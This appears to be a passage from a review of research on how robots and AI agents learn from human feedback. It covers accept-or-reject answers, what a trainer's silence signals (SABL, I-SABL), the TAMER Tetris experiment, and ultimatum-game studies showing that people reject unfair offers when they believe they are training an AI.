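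Callaghan then had 11 people teach a simulated robot that chose its own questions without considering how much effort they took to answer. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations, corrections and pairwise choices, so the study provides little evidence of how well it could have learned from real people's accept-or-reject feedback.

### Is a yes or no really cheap?

INQUIRE counts a verdict as half the effort of a pairwise choice. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between kinds of feedback, but the order may not be the one INQUIRE uses. Narcomey and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that comparisons tend to be less mentally demanding than corrections or labels.

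If a yes or no counts as a label, giving one should take more effort than choosing between two plans, and the robot would have little reason to ask for a yes or no. This is plausible, because someone comparing two plans doesn't have to decide how good a plan must be to accept it. But they do have to watch both plans, which could be tedious if each takes several minutes.

The effort a question takes also depends on the equipment. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared the workload of 12 people who made pairwise choices with that of 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the choices and 31.7 for the demonstrations. With physical demand left out, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Callaghan's study, people placed toppings with a mouse, so a demonstration there would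 have taken little physical effort.

One set of costs may not suit all users. An earlier study by Merker, Walker and Bobu, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), suggests that no single kind of feedback works for everyone.

### Features that people overlook

The answer models so far assume that people consider everything they care about. But someone watching a robot carry coffee across a desk may concentrate on whether the cup stays upright and not notice how close it passes to their laptop. If the robot assumes full attention, it may conclude that they don't care about the laptop.

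Merker and colleagues add attention to the answer model. In place of a single β, each feature gets its own, so a person judges a plan by

Σ βₗ × wₗ × φₗ(plan)

Here wₗ is how much the person cares about feature l, and φₗ is the feature's value for the plan, such as the distance from the laptop. If βₗ is zero, the feature doesn't affect the answer, no matter how much the person cares about it.

Their robot starts with demonstrations and looks for features that the person seems to have neglected. It discards what it had inferred about those features, keeps the rest, and asks pairwise questions to fill the gap. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, discarding the misleading inferences improved the robot's results over a standard method by 13% on average after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

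Merker and colleagues then tested both measures on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. Discarding the misleading inferences and telling people where to look each improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

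That participant's concern was valid, because if people think only about the laptop, the robot can't learn from their answers how they would trade off the laptop's safety against keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

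The study used choices between pairs of plans, and the problem may be worse with accept-or-reject feedback. Comparing two plans that differ mainly in their distance from the laptop draws a person's attention to the laptop. A single plan offers no such contrast, so the person may accept it only because the coffee didn't spill.

### The moment when someone steps in

With INQUIRE, the robot decides when to ask, but a person watching a robot can also interrupt it, and the timing of the interruption may help show what they want. If the robot is moving towards the red hole, someone who wants the red one has little reason to step in early, while someone who wants the blue one may grab the arm at once.

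Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea with data from 120 people. Each watched a robot arm put shapes into colour-matched holes 64 times, and could grab and move the arm at any point. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in for each possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to favour the goals under which the person was likely to step in when they did.

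When the robot knew only where the person had taken hold of the arm and the direction of their first push, combining this with timing gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone, as long as the data left out corrections in the last tenth of the movement. With those included, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, since people usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing might be more useful for a bare "stop", which has no such end point, but Wang and colleagues studied only physical corrections.

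They also found that a plan's value isn't enough to predict when people will object. A model using seven features of the motion predicted interventions better than one using only the path's efficiency. In the experiment that supplied the data, people tended to step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

All the participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, although it was following planned routes, and they expected a bonus for its successes. Since everyone had the same instructions, Wang and colleagues can't tell whether people would have stepped in at different moments if they had thought the robot wasn't learning.

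A robot that controls the timing of its questions may lose some of this information. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people. One group gave feedback when the system asked for it, and another whenever they chose. Unprompted feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt.

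## A learner that works out what a trainer's silence means

Customers in the mock restaurant sometimes didn't press the button even though the robot had failed, and silence can mean different things from different people. Some dog trainers give a treat when the dog gets something right and ignore its mistakes, so their silence means the dog was wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means it was right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner called Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) that takes these habits into account. An extension, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits as it learns.

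Volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could press one key to praise the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. The learner had to learn the right direction for each of the 12 points separately, because it didn't know which points were on the same side of the screen.

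### When silence means yes and when it means no

The trainer's strategy consists of two probabilities. The first, μ⁺, is the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action they think is correct. The second, μ⁻, is the chance that they stay silent after one they think is wrong. Trainers also misjudge an action with probability ε. This gives the answer model:

| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was wrong |
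|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Silence has two terms because a trainer may judge the action correctly and say nothing, or misjudge it and say nothing.

Suppose a rat appears at a new point, the dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. Beforehand, each of the four directions had a 25% chance of being correct, and the trainer misjudges 5% of actions. Bayes' rule then gives very different probabilities that left was correct for three kinds of trainer.

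| Strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance of silence if left is correct | Chance of silence if left is wrong | Probability that left is correct, after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused: praises correct actions, ignores mistakes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 5% |
| Punishment-focused: punishes mistakes, ignores correct actions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 67% |
| Balanced: usually responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |

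Praise would have raised the probability to 86% and punishment would have lowered it to 2%, whichever of the three strategies the trainer used. The factor 1 − μ⁺ appears in both columns for praise, and 1 − μ⁻ appears in both for punishment, so both factors cancel out. The learner needs to know the strategy only to interpret silence.

Many other learners turn feedback into numbers, with +1 for praise, −1 for punishment and 0 for silence. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that it is unclear what a learner should do with a zero, which is better than a punishment but worse than praise. If a trainer praises a correct action once and then silently approves of it nine times, the action's average score falls from 1 to 0.1.

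### Inferring the strategy and the goal together

The designer has to tell SABL the trainer's strategy in advance, and the wrong setting can make it read every silence backwards. I-SABL treats the strategy as a second unknown. For each possible rule λ, it adds up the probability of everything that has happened so far over all the strategies s that the trainer might be using, and it picks the rule with the highest total:

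best rule = the λ that maximises Σₛ P(history, s | λ)

Explicit feedback about one rat can change what silence means for another. Suppose the three strategies in the table are equally likely at first. If the trainer's first response is silence, the learner's probability that left is correct stays at 25%, because the reward-focused and punishment-focused readings cancel out. If the trainer had already praised the dog for an action at another point, the same silence would lower that probability to 10%, because praise is nine times as likely from a reward-focused or balanced trainer as from a punishment-focused one. If the trainer had punished the dog there instead, the silence would raise it to 49%.

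With 12 points and four directions there are almost 17 million possible rules, and I-SABL allows μ⁺ and μ⁻ to take any value between 0 and 1. So it uses a standard shortcut called expectation maximisation. It starts with a random rule and works out which strategies would best explain the history if that rule were correct. It then uses those strategies to choose a better rule, and repeats the two steps until the rule stops changing. For each point, it chooses the action with the highest value of

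α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α is larger when the trainer makes fewer errors. The weight β is positive if silence seems to follow correct actions, negative if it seems to follow mistakes, and close to zero if the trainer is equally likely to be silent after either.

### Volunteers and paid workers as trainers

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers, who included university students and members of dog-training forums. They counted a session as reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the mistakes, and defined the other strategies similarly. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 were balanced and six were punishment-focused. In the other three, the trainer rarely responded.

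These proportions depend heavily on who the trainers are. In the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the sessions where the learner got at least half of the rule right, 86% were balanced and 11% reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

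The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers, one ignoring silence and the other counting it as zero. SABL learned the complete rule in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two, and needed significantly fewer actions to do so. But Loftin and colleagues had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which makes silence uninformative, so its advantage can't have come from interpreting silence. The advantage may have come partly from how SABL handled repeated key presses. It counted only the last press after each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other two learners added up every press.

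The second study is the better test of interpreting silence. It compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the complete rule in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, but there was no significant difference in how quickly they got half or three-quarters of the rule right. This makes sense, because I-SABL needs some explicit answers before it can tell what silence means. Nearly all the trainers had some experience with dogs, and they began about three-quarters of the sessions with a reward-focused strategy, which suits I-SABL. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers answered explicitly after both correct and wrong actions, so I-SABL would have had less of an advantage with them.

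The user studies counted the dog's actions, not the trainer's key presses, so the only figures for how many explicit answers each learner needed come from a simulation. In it, a program taught an agent to reach a hidden target on a grid while avoiding certain squares. There were 192 possible goals.

| Simulated trainer | Learner | Steps needed | Explicit answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | I-SABL | 69 | 54 |
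| Reward-focused | SABL, told the strategy | 65 | 51 |
| Reward-focused | SABL, ignoring silence | 153 | 71 |
| Punishment-focused | I-SABL | 76 | 15 |
| Punishment-focused | SABL, told the strategy | 51 | 11 |
| Punishment-focused | SABL, ignoring silence | 191 | 37 |

When SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's real strategy, it failed to learn the goal in most runs. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so having to infer the strategy did little to reduce its performance.

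I-SABL reduced the number of explicit answers needed most with the punishment-focused trainer, because that trainer responds less often as the agent makes fewer mistakes, and I-SABL treats the silence as approval. Real trainers almost never used that strategy. With the reward-focused trainer, I-SABL clearly needed fewer steps, but the difference in explicit answers could have been due to chance. The simulation didn't include the learners that use numbers.

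### Praise as encouragement and advice

SABL treats praise and punishment as judgments of the last action. An earlier experiment suggests that people also use them for other purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send the robot positive or negative messages of any strength and click on an object to show what a message was about.

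Many people used these messages as advice, although the instructions described them as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf doesn't help bake a cake, so they must have been telling her what to pick up next. SABL would credit that praise to whatever Sophie had just done. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could accept guidance, and it learned significantly better on several measures.

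On average, 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have stopped giving negative feedback because she didn't visibly react to it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback* (2025) tests whether this positive bias is stronger when people judge the movements of a cute robot. According to the same study, too much positive feedback can prevent a robot from reaching its best behaviour.

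Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that people use negative feedback both to judge what the robot has done and to indicate what they want it to do next. SABL uses the same error rate for praise and punishment, so it can't represent a trainer who often praises a wrong action to be kind but rarely punishes a correct one.

People also gave Sophie more feedback per action as training went on. In interviews, they said they did this after realising that their feedback was helping her learn. This is direct evidence that knowing about the learning changes how people give feedback, but it is weak because it relies on self-reports and Sophie was also getting better at the task over the same period.

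### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could try to avoid the inference by telling people how the system will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time.

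All 26 people first judged two videos without being told anything about silence. Then 13 were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they wouldn't recognise them. A learner then played 1,000 games using each set of answers, combined with what it learned from its own scores.

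On one of the two boards, the learner averaged 413 points with feedback people gave before they heard anything about silence, 410 with feedback from people who had heard that silence meant "could do better", and 371 with feedback from those who had heard that it meant "no mistake". Without any human feedback, it averaged 354. The order was the same on the other board, with smaller gaps.

The instructions changed the threshold for acceptance as well as the meaning of silence. People in the "no mistake" group were told to press the "correct" key only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, while those in the other group were told to press it whenever Pac-Man was doing reasonably well. The difference in thresholds may explain part of the gap.

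Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even with people who had been told that silence would count as disapproval. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) misreports the experiment as showing that a learner must match its interpretation of silence to the instructions people were given.

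It also doesn't follow that people mean silence as approval, because treating it that way could have helped even if their silences meant nothing. The actions in the videos were better than random ones, and with no human answers at all, a learner did better treating every action as good than treating every action as bad. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest trying other tasks.

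Designers of chat systems face a similar problem with replies that contain neither praise nor complaint. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies users' replies as positive or negative, with a neutral category in one version. Its prompt includes the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral." Like SABL with a fixed strategy, this rule interprets such replies the same way for every user.

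### From single actions to whole plans

The trainers in these experiments mostly judged one action at a time, and the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared. SABL's equations would also work for whole plans, with "acceptable plan" in place of "correct action". Suppose a robot brings milky tea without sugar and the person, who wants exactly one of the eight drinks, says nothing. With the same numbers as before, the probability that they wanted that drink rises from 12.5% to 47% if they are punishment-focused and falls to 2% if they are reward-focused.

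But the robot would have far fewer answers to infer the strategy from. The dog made up to 30 attempts a minute, while a robot that makes an afternoon drink gets one answer a day. The person might also be silent because they have left the room or haven't tasted the tea yet. Other signals could help. Candon is studying how robots can combine explicit feedback with people's non-verbal behaviour (*Towards Better Robot Learners*, 2025).

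A robot can use the same kind of joint inference to estimate how strict a person is. When someone accepted both milky tea without sugar and sweet tea without milk, the robot's conclusion depended on whether it assumed the person was strict or easy-going. It can instead start with equal probabilities for the two. Averaged over the eight goals, an easy-going person would accept both drinks 25% of the time and a strict one 3% of the time, so the probability that the person is easy-going rises to 89%. The probability of being the person's goal is then 37% for milky tea with sugar and 37% for plain tea.

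The second unknown could also include whether the person knows the robot is learning. The robot would need one model of how people answer when they give literal feedback and another of how they answer when they are teaching, and it would judge from the answers which model fits better. This is harder than interpreting silence. I-SABL can infer a trainer's strategy because praise and punishment mean the same thing under every strategy. But a person who is teaching may reject a drink they would otherwise have accepted, because they want the robot to bring sugar in future, so the meaning of an explicit "no" can change too.

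The strategy may also change as the learner improves. In the first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant at first rewarded every success and let mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished mistakes once it had "learned" the correct action. This trainer's silence suggested a mistake early on, but later it no longer did and may even have suggested a correct action. I-SABL assumes a single strategy for the whole session, so it would misinterpret at least some of those silences.

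## An experiment that told some trainers the agent was learning and others that it was not

Sophie's trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised she was learning from it, but she was also improving at the time, which may explain the increase. A better test gives two groups the same agent and tells only one group that the agent is learning from their feedback. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, ran such a test with Tetris in what they call the critique experiment. They expected that knowing about the learning would change how often people gave feedback and how well the agents learned, but found no significant difference in either.

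### How the agent learned

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces of different shapes together to form solid horizontal lines, which then disappear. The game ends when the pieces stack too high. The agent chose where each piece would land, and people judged each placement separately rather than judging whole plans.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, call the learning method TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback, rather than keeping a probability for each possible goal, and always makes the move for which it predicts the most praise. When choosing a move, it ignores feedback it might receive later. Knox and Stone reason that a person judging a move already takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't have to.

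The Tetris agent described each placement by 46 features, such as how many holes it adds to the stack. The predicted feedback is a weighted sum of these features. After the trainer responds, the agent adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feedback − prediction) × feature value

Suppose all the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.01. The agent leaves one hole, and the trainer gives feedback of −2. The agent had predicted 0, so the weight for holes becomes 0.01 × (−2 − 0) × 1 = −0.02. If the next piece could go in two places that differ only in whether they leave a hole, the agent now picks the one that doesn't.

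If the trainer does nothing, TAMER's weights stay as they are, so unlike I-SABL, it learns nothing from silence. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent was already good enough. In their 2009 study, nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

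### Teachers and critics

The participants in the critique experiment were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers told 27 of them, the teachers, that the agent would learn from their feedback. They told the other 30, the critics, to critique a recording of an agent learning. In fact, the agent was learning from both groups.

Each trainer had one key for positive feedback and one for negative. Pressing a key repeatedly made the feedback stronger, up to 4 in either direction. While one piece was falling, trainers could judge where the previous one had landed, so the agent could always match the feedback to the right move.

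The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Most expected the teachers to settle for an agent that played reasonably well, then give much less feedback and perhaps end up with worse agents than the critics. If so, designers might have to mislead people to get enough feedback. But people who knew they were teaching might instead pay more attention, respond more often and train better agents.

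Knox and colleagues divided the first 720 placements of each session into nine intervals of 80 and counted how often people gave feedback in each. To measure what the agent had learned, they saved a copy of it after every interval, let the copy play 20 games without further training, and averaged the number of lines it cleared.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback (all p-values were above 0.60) or in how well their agents played (all above 0.33), and neither gap changed significantly over the session. If the teachers had lost interest once the agent played well, they should have given less feedback than the critics in the later intervals, but there was no significant sign of this.

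A high p-value doesn't show that two groups are alike, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit "no difference" than a rival hypothesis that allows for differences of many sizes. The Bayes factor was 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for final performance. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up a little over 80% confident, on each measure, that there was no difference.

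Knox and colleagues offer two explanations. Either knowing about the learning had little effect on people's feedback, or it did affect the feedback but TAMER was robust to the change.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

With 27 people in one group and 30 in the other, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment. It would detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations a little less than half the time, and a difference of 0.3 about one time in five.

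The Bayes factors don't solve this problem. The rival hypothesis assigns a 50% probability to differences larger than one standard deviation, so a modest real difference would tend to count as support for "no difference". Even if the two averages had been identical, the Bayes factor could have reached only about 5. Against a rival hypothesis with expected effects half as large, it could not have exceeded 2.9, just below the 3 that researchers commonly treat as substantial evidence.

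The published Bayes factors imply that the groups were about 0.1 standard deviations apart in feedback frequency and 0.16 in final performance. The margin of error is about 0.5 in either direction, so a very large effect is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible.

Performance was also an especially noisy measure, because agents tended to learn the game either well or hardly at all. In a second experiment with the same learning method, 47 of 79 people trained agents that were clearing more than 100 lines per game by the ninth interval, while 23 trained agents that were clearing at most one. If 60% of the teachers' agents had learned the game well, about 90% of the critics' agents would have had to do so for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

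The measure can still detect some effects. In the second experiment, the agents in two of the three groups sometimes made moves they predicted the trainer would like less. These agents learned significantly less than the agents in the third group, even though the groups had only 19 to 30 people.

Knox and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to deceive people about whether they are teaching. Deception would be tempting only if it produced much better agents, so the evidence supports this advice better than it supports the claim that awareness has no effect.

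### Did the critics believe the story?

The paper doesn't report checking whether the critics believed they were watching a recording, and the agent's behavior gave them some reason to doubt it. A critic who punished the agent for a few holes might have seen it start to avoid them. But a recorded agent would have improved too, and its original trainer would probably also have punished it for holes, so the critics may have believed it anyway.

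If some critics guessed that the agent was learning, the experiment would have understated the difference between the groups. For example, if a third of the critics guessed this and behaved like the teachers, a true difference of 0.76 standard deviations would have shrunk to about 0.5, and the experiment would have failed to detect it more than half the time.

Both groups also knew they were watching a learner. They differed only in whether they thought it was learning from them, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether people are more patient with any beginner. There is some evidence that seeing a robot learn affects how people judge it. *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* reports that people rated a learning robot's capabilities higher even when it performed worse.

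### What the two measures leave out

The instructions may have hidden a difference in how often the two groups gave feedback. They told people to press one key if the agent had made a good move and the other if it had made a bad one, which left little room to decide whether to respond. Both groups responded often. In the second experiment, the instructions told people to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and people with the same kind of agent then gave less feedback.

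Information about the agent can change how much feedback people give. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Those who saw a display of the agent's progress or its uncertainty gave more feedback than those who saw neither. But only the progress display led to better agents, so the amount of feedback is a poor measure of its usefulness.

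Frequency also doesn't show whether the feedback was positive or negative. Suppose two people each respond to 80 of 100 moves, one with 50 positive answers and 30 negative, and the other with the reverse. They have the same frequency but very different acceptance thresholds. Knox and colleagues report that positive feedback outweighed negative in both groups, but not whether the balance differed between teachers and critics. That comparison would matter most for a robot that learns from accept-or-reject feedback.

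The agents' performance could reveal some of these changes indirectly, but with TAMER, others would not affect performance. For example, if a trainer doubles the strength of every answer, all the weights double and the agent makes exactly the same moves.

| Possible effect of knowing about the learning | Would it change frequency? | Would it change performance? |
|---|---|---|
| People stop responding once the agent plays well | Yes | Not much, because the agent keeps what it has learned |
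| People give stronger feedback on every move | No | No |
| People punish moves they would otherwise have praised | No | Only if the agent comes to prefer different moves |
| People judge moves by different features | No | Yes, if the new features are a better or worse guide to good play |

The last row is a realistic possibility. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. Everyone saw the robot make the same mistakes. Nine people gave partial credit only for how many of the correct cards the robot had picked, seven only for how far its three cards obeyed the rules, and 20 for both. In simulations, some of these ways of scoring trained a learner significantly better than others.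 Since everyone scored every attempt, counting how often people gave feedback would have shown no difference between the three groups.

Georgiou and colleagues told all their participants that the robot would learn from the scores later, so they didn't test whether knowing this changed the scores. But because all the participants judged the same moves, the researchers could compare their scores. In the critique experiment, each agent's moves depended on the feedback it had already received, so the teachers and critics were soon judging different games. If the critics had watched a real recording and the teachers had unknowingly watched the same one, the researchers could have compared the two groups' answers move by move.

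This would have helped to separate the two explanations. The similar frequencies support the first, that people's feedback hardly changed, but only in the number of answers. TAMER may well have been robust to changes in the strength of the feedback or in people's thresholds, but the published results don't show whether either changed.

### When teaching and judging lead to the same answer

Even a larger experiment might have found little, because Tetris gives people few reasons to answer differently when they are teaching. Everyone wanted the agent to clear lines, so praising a good move was both a fair judgment of it and a sensible way to get more moves like it. The person who wanted milky tea with sugar did have a reason to answer differently, because accepting unsweetened tea once might have meant getting it every day.

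In Tetris too, feedback meant to teach can differ from feedback meant to judge. In 2009, Knox and Stone suggested to their trainers that if the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, they could punish it more often and praise it less until it did, and then reward it heavily. Someone who followed this advice would punish moves they might otherwise have let pass. But people in the critique experiment were asked whether each move was good or bad, which encourages literal feedback from both teachers and critics.

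So the result may not apply when people have a reason to steer the learner. Awareness did change people's answers in two later experiments. In one, people accepted or rejected offers of money while training an AI. In the other, listeners learned what a music recommender used to infer their tastes.

### From moves to plans

There seems to be no similar experiment in which people accept or reject a robot's whole plans. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) came a little closer by using TAMER to train Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. Nexi announced its next action while still carrying out the current one, and the trainer had separate buttons for judging each. This lets a robot learn from a "no" before it makes a serious mistake, but Nexi announced only one action at a time.

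A recent experiment on feedback about whole plans varied what people knew about the environment, but not what they knew about the learning. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) showed 211 people routes planned for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants then chose between pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points on them, and placed obstacles that forced Elfie to replan from that point. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan.

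The instructions changed how likely people thought Elfie was to slip, which changed their feedback. This held for all three kinds of feedback, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. A robot without information about people's beliefs about the ground might infer that those who had heard it was slippery just liked long routes. Unlike information about the ground, knowing that the planner is learning doesn't change which plan is best, only what an answer will lead to later.

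Researchers could use the same set-up to test whether knowing about the learning changes people's feedback. They could show two groups identical plans and tell only one group that the planner would learn from their answers. Because the plans would be fixed in advance, participants couldn't notice the planner responding to their feedback, and the researchers could compare the groups' answers plan by plan. Participants would also need a goal that the plans kept missing slightly, so that they had a reason to reject a plan that was good enough.

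## People who accept or reject offers of money while training an AI

In the *ultimatum game*, a standard economics experiment, people have a clearer reason than in Tetris to answer differently when they are teaching. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money such as $10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects.

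People often refuse offers below about 30% of the total, although a responder who cared only about the money in this round would accept any offer above zero. If an AI will learn from the answers, someone might be willing to take $2 today but not want the AI to learn that $2 is enough.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more offers of money when they know their answers will train an AI. They told only some responders about the training. These responders accepted fewer unfair offers than the others, although every refusal cost them money.

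### How an offer differs from a plan

The game suits the subject because the responder either accepts or rejects a proposal, and the researchers know exactly how much money the responder loses by rejecting it. They can therefore express a person's acceptance threshold in dollars, which would be hard to do if the proposal offered a cup of tea instead of money.

An offer is much simpler than a plan, though, because it is a single number. The responder doesn't have to follow a sequence of actions, and the proposer doesn't have to guess which part the responder disliked. Rejecting an offer also costs the proposer money, so a rejection can be a punishment as well as a judgment. The responder loses the offered money for good, whereas someone who rejects a robot's plan can usually expect another one.

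### Giving up money to train an AI

In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds online. In each round they saw an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. The screen showed an AI as the proposer in half the rounds and another participant in the rest. At the start, 110 people learned that their answers would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. With every offer, they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 people saw neither.

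Participants had little money at stake because each received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Someone who rejected every offer of $1, $2 or $3 gave up five cents on average.

People training the AI accepted fewer of those offers, which the researchers counted as unfair. The two groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 or more. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for the unfair offers. The Tetris experiment, with 57 people, would have missed an effect of this size about three times in four.

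These people may simply have been giving up money now to earn more later. The bonus rose to 15% in the later session, so an improvement of only about 33 cents in the AI's offers would have repaid someone for rejecting every unfair offer. In an account by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, Kool calls this result "not super surprising", since many studies show that people accept small losses now for later gains.

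The second experiment tested this explanation with 335 people in three groups. One group trained an AI that they would meet again, and another trained an AI that only other participants would meet. The third heard nothing about training. The table shows how much less often the training groups accepted offers than the third group did. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

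| Experiment | Who would meet the AI | Gap for offers of $1 to $3 | Gap for offers of $4 to $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.36 | None |
| Second | The participant | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second | Other participants | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People training an AI for others rejected unfair offers as often as people training one for themselves, so the prospect of better offers can't fully explain the rejections. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people intrinsically want to make AI fair. They also mention reciprocity as a possible motive, since participants may have hoped somebody else was training a fair AI for them.

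The gap for fair offers in the second experiment came mainly from offers of $4, which the researchers counted as fair even though they give the proposer the larger share. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The gap for unfair offers was nearly twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, under the same instructions, though that difference could be due to chance. People tend to accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so Treiman and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect holds with larger payments.

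### Answers that stay strict after the training ends

A later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, people who thought they were training an AI proposer rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

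The TRIADS account also describes a version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI. The results were again very similar. This counts against reciprocity, but it also makes it harder to explain the rejections as an attempt to help other people, since teaching the AI to be fair helps nobody if no one will receive its offers. Participants may have assumed that somebody would use the AI eventually. Or the mere mention of training may have made them stricter, without any thought about what the AI would do later.

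The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, participants returned two or three days later and played as they had in the first session. If they had been rejecting offers only to teach the AI, they should have accepted more in the second session.

Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit, which is possible, but the first session took only about five minutes, a short time to form a habit that lasts for days. People may instead have wanted to be consistent, or may have decided during the first session what a fair offer was and kept to it. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* supports the idea that such preferences can change. Its participants answered ultimatum offers before and after learning another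 person's preferences, and their own dislike of unequal splits changed.

The strict answers mislead a learner if they are a habit, because the person still has their old preference, but they are accurate if the person's idea of fairness has changed. In either case, a designer can't get unaffected answers by telling people that the learning is off, at least not a few days after telling them it was on.

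### Rejecting offers even when it doesn't pay

In the experiments described so far, people who wanted to earn more from the AI later had a reason to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) removed this reason by changing the AI's role. The AI would learn to respond to offers, and in a later session participants would propose splits for it to accept or reject.

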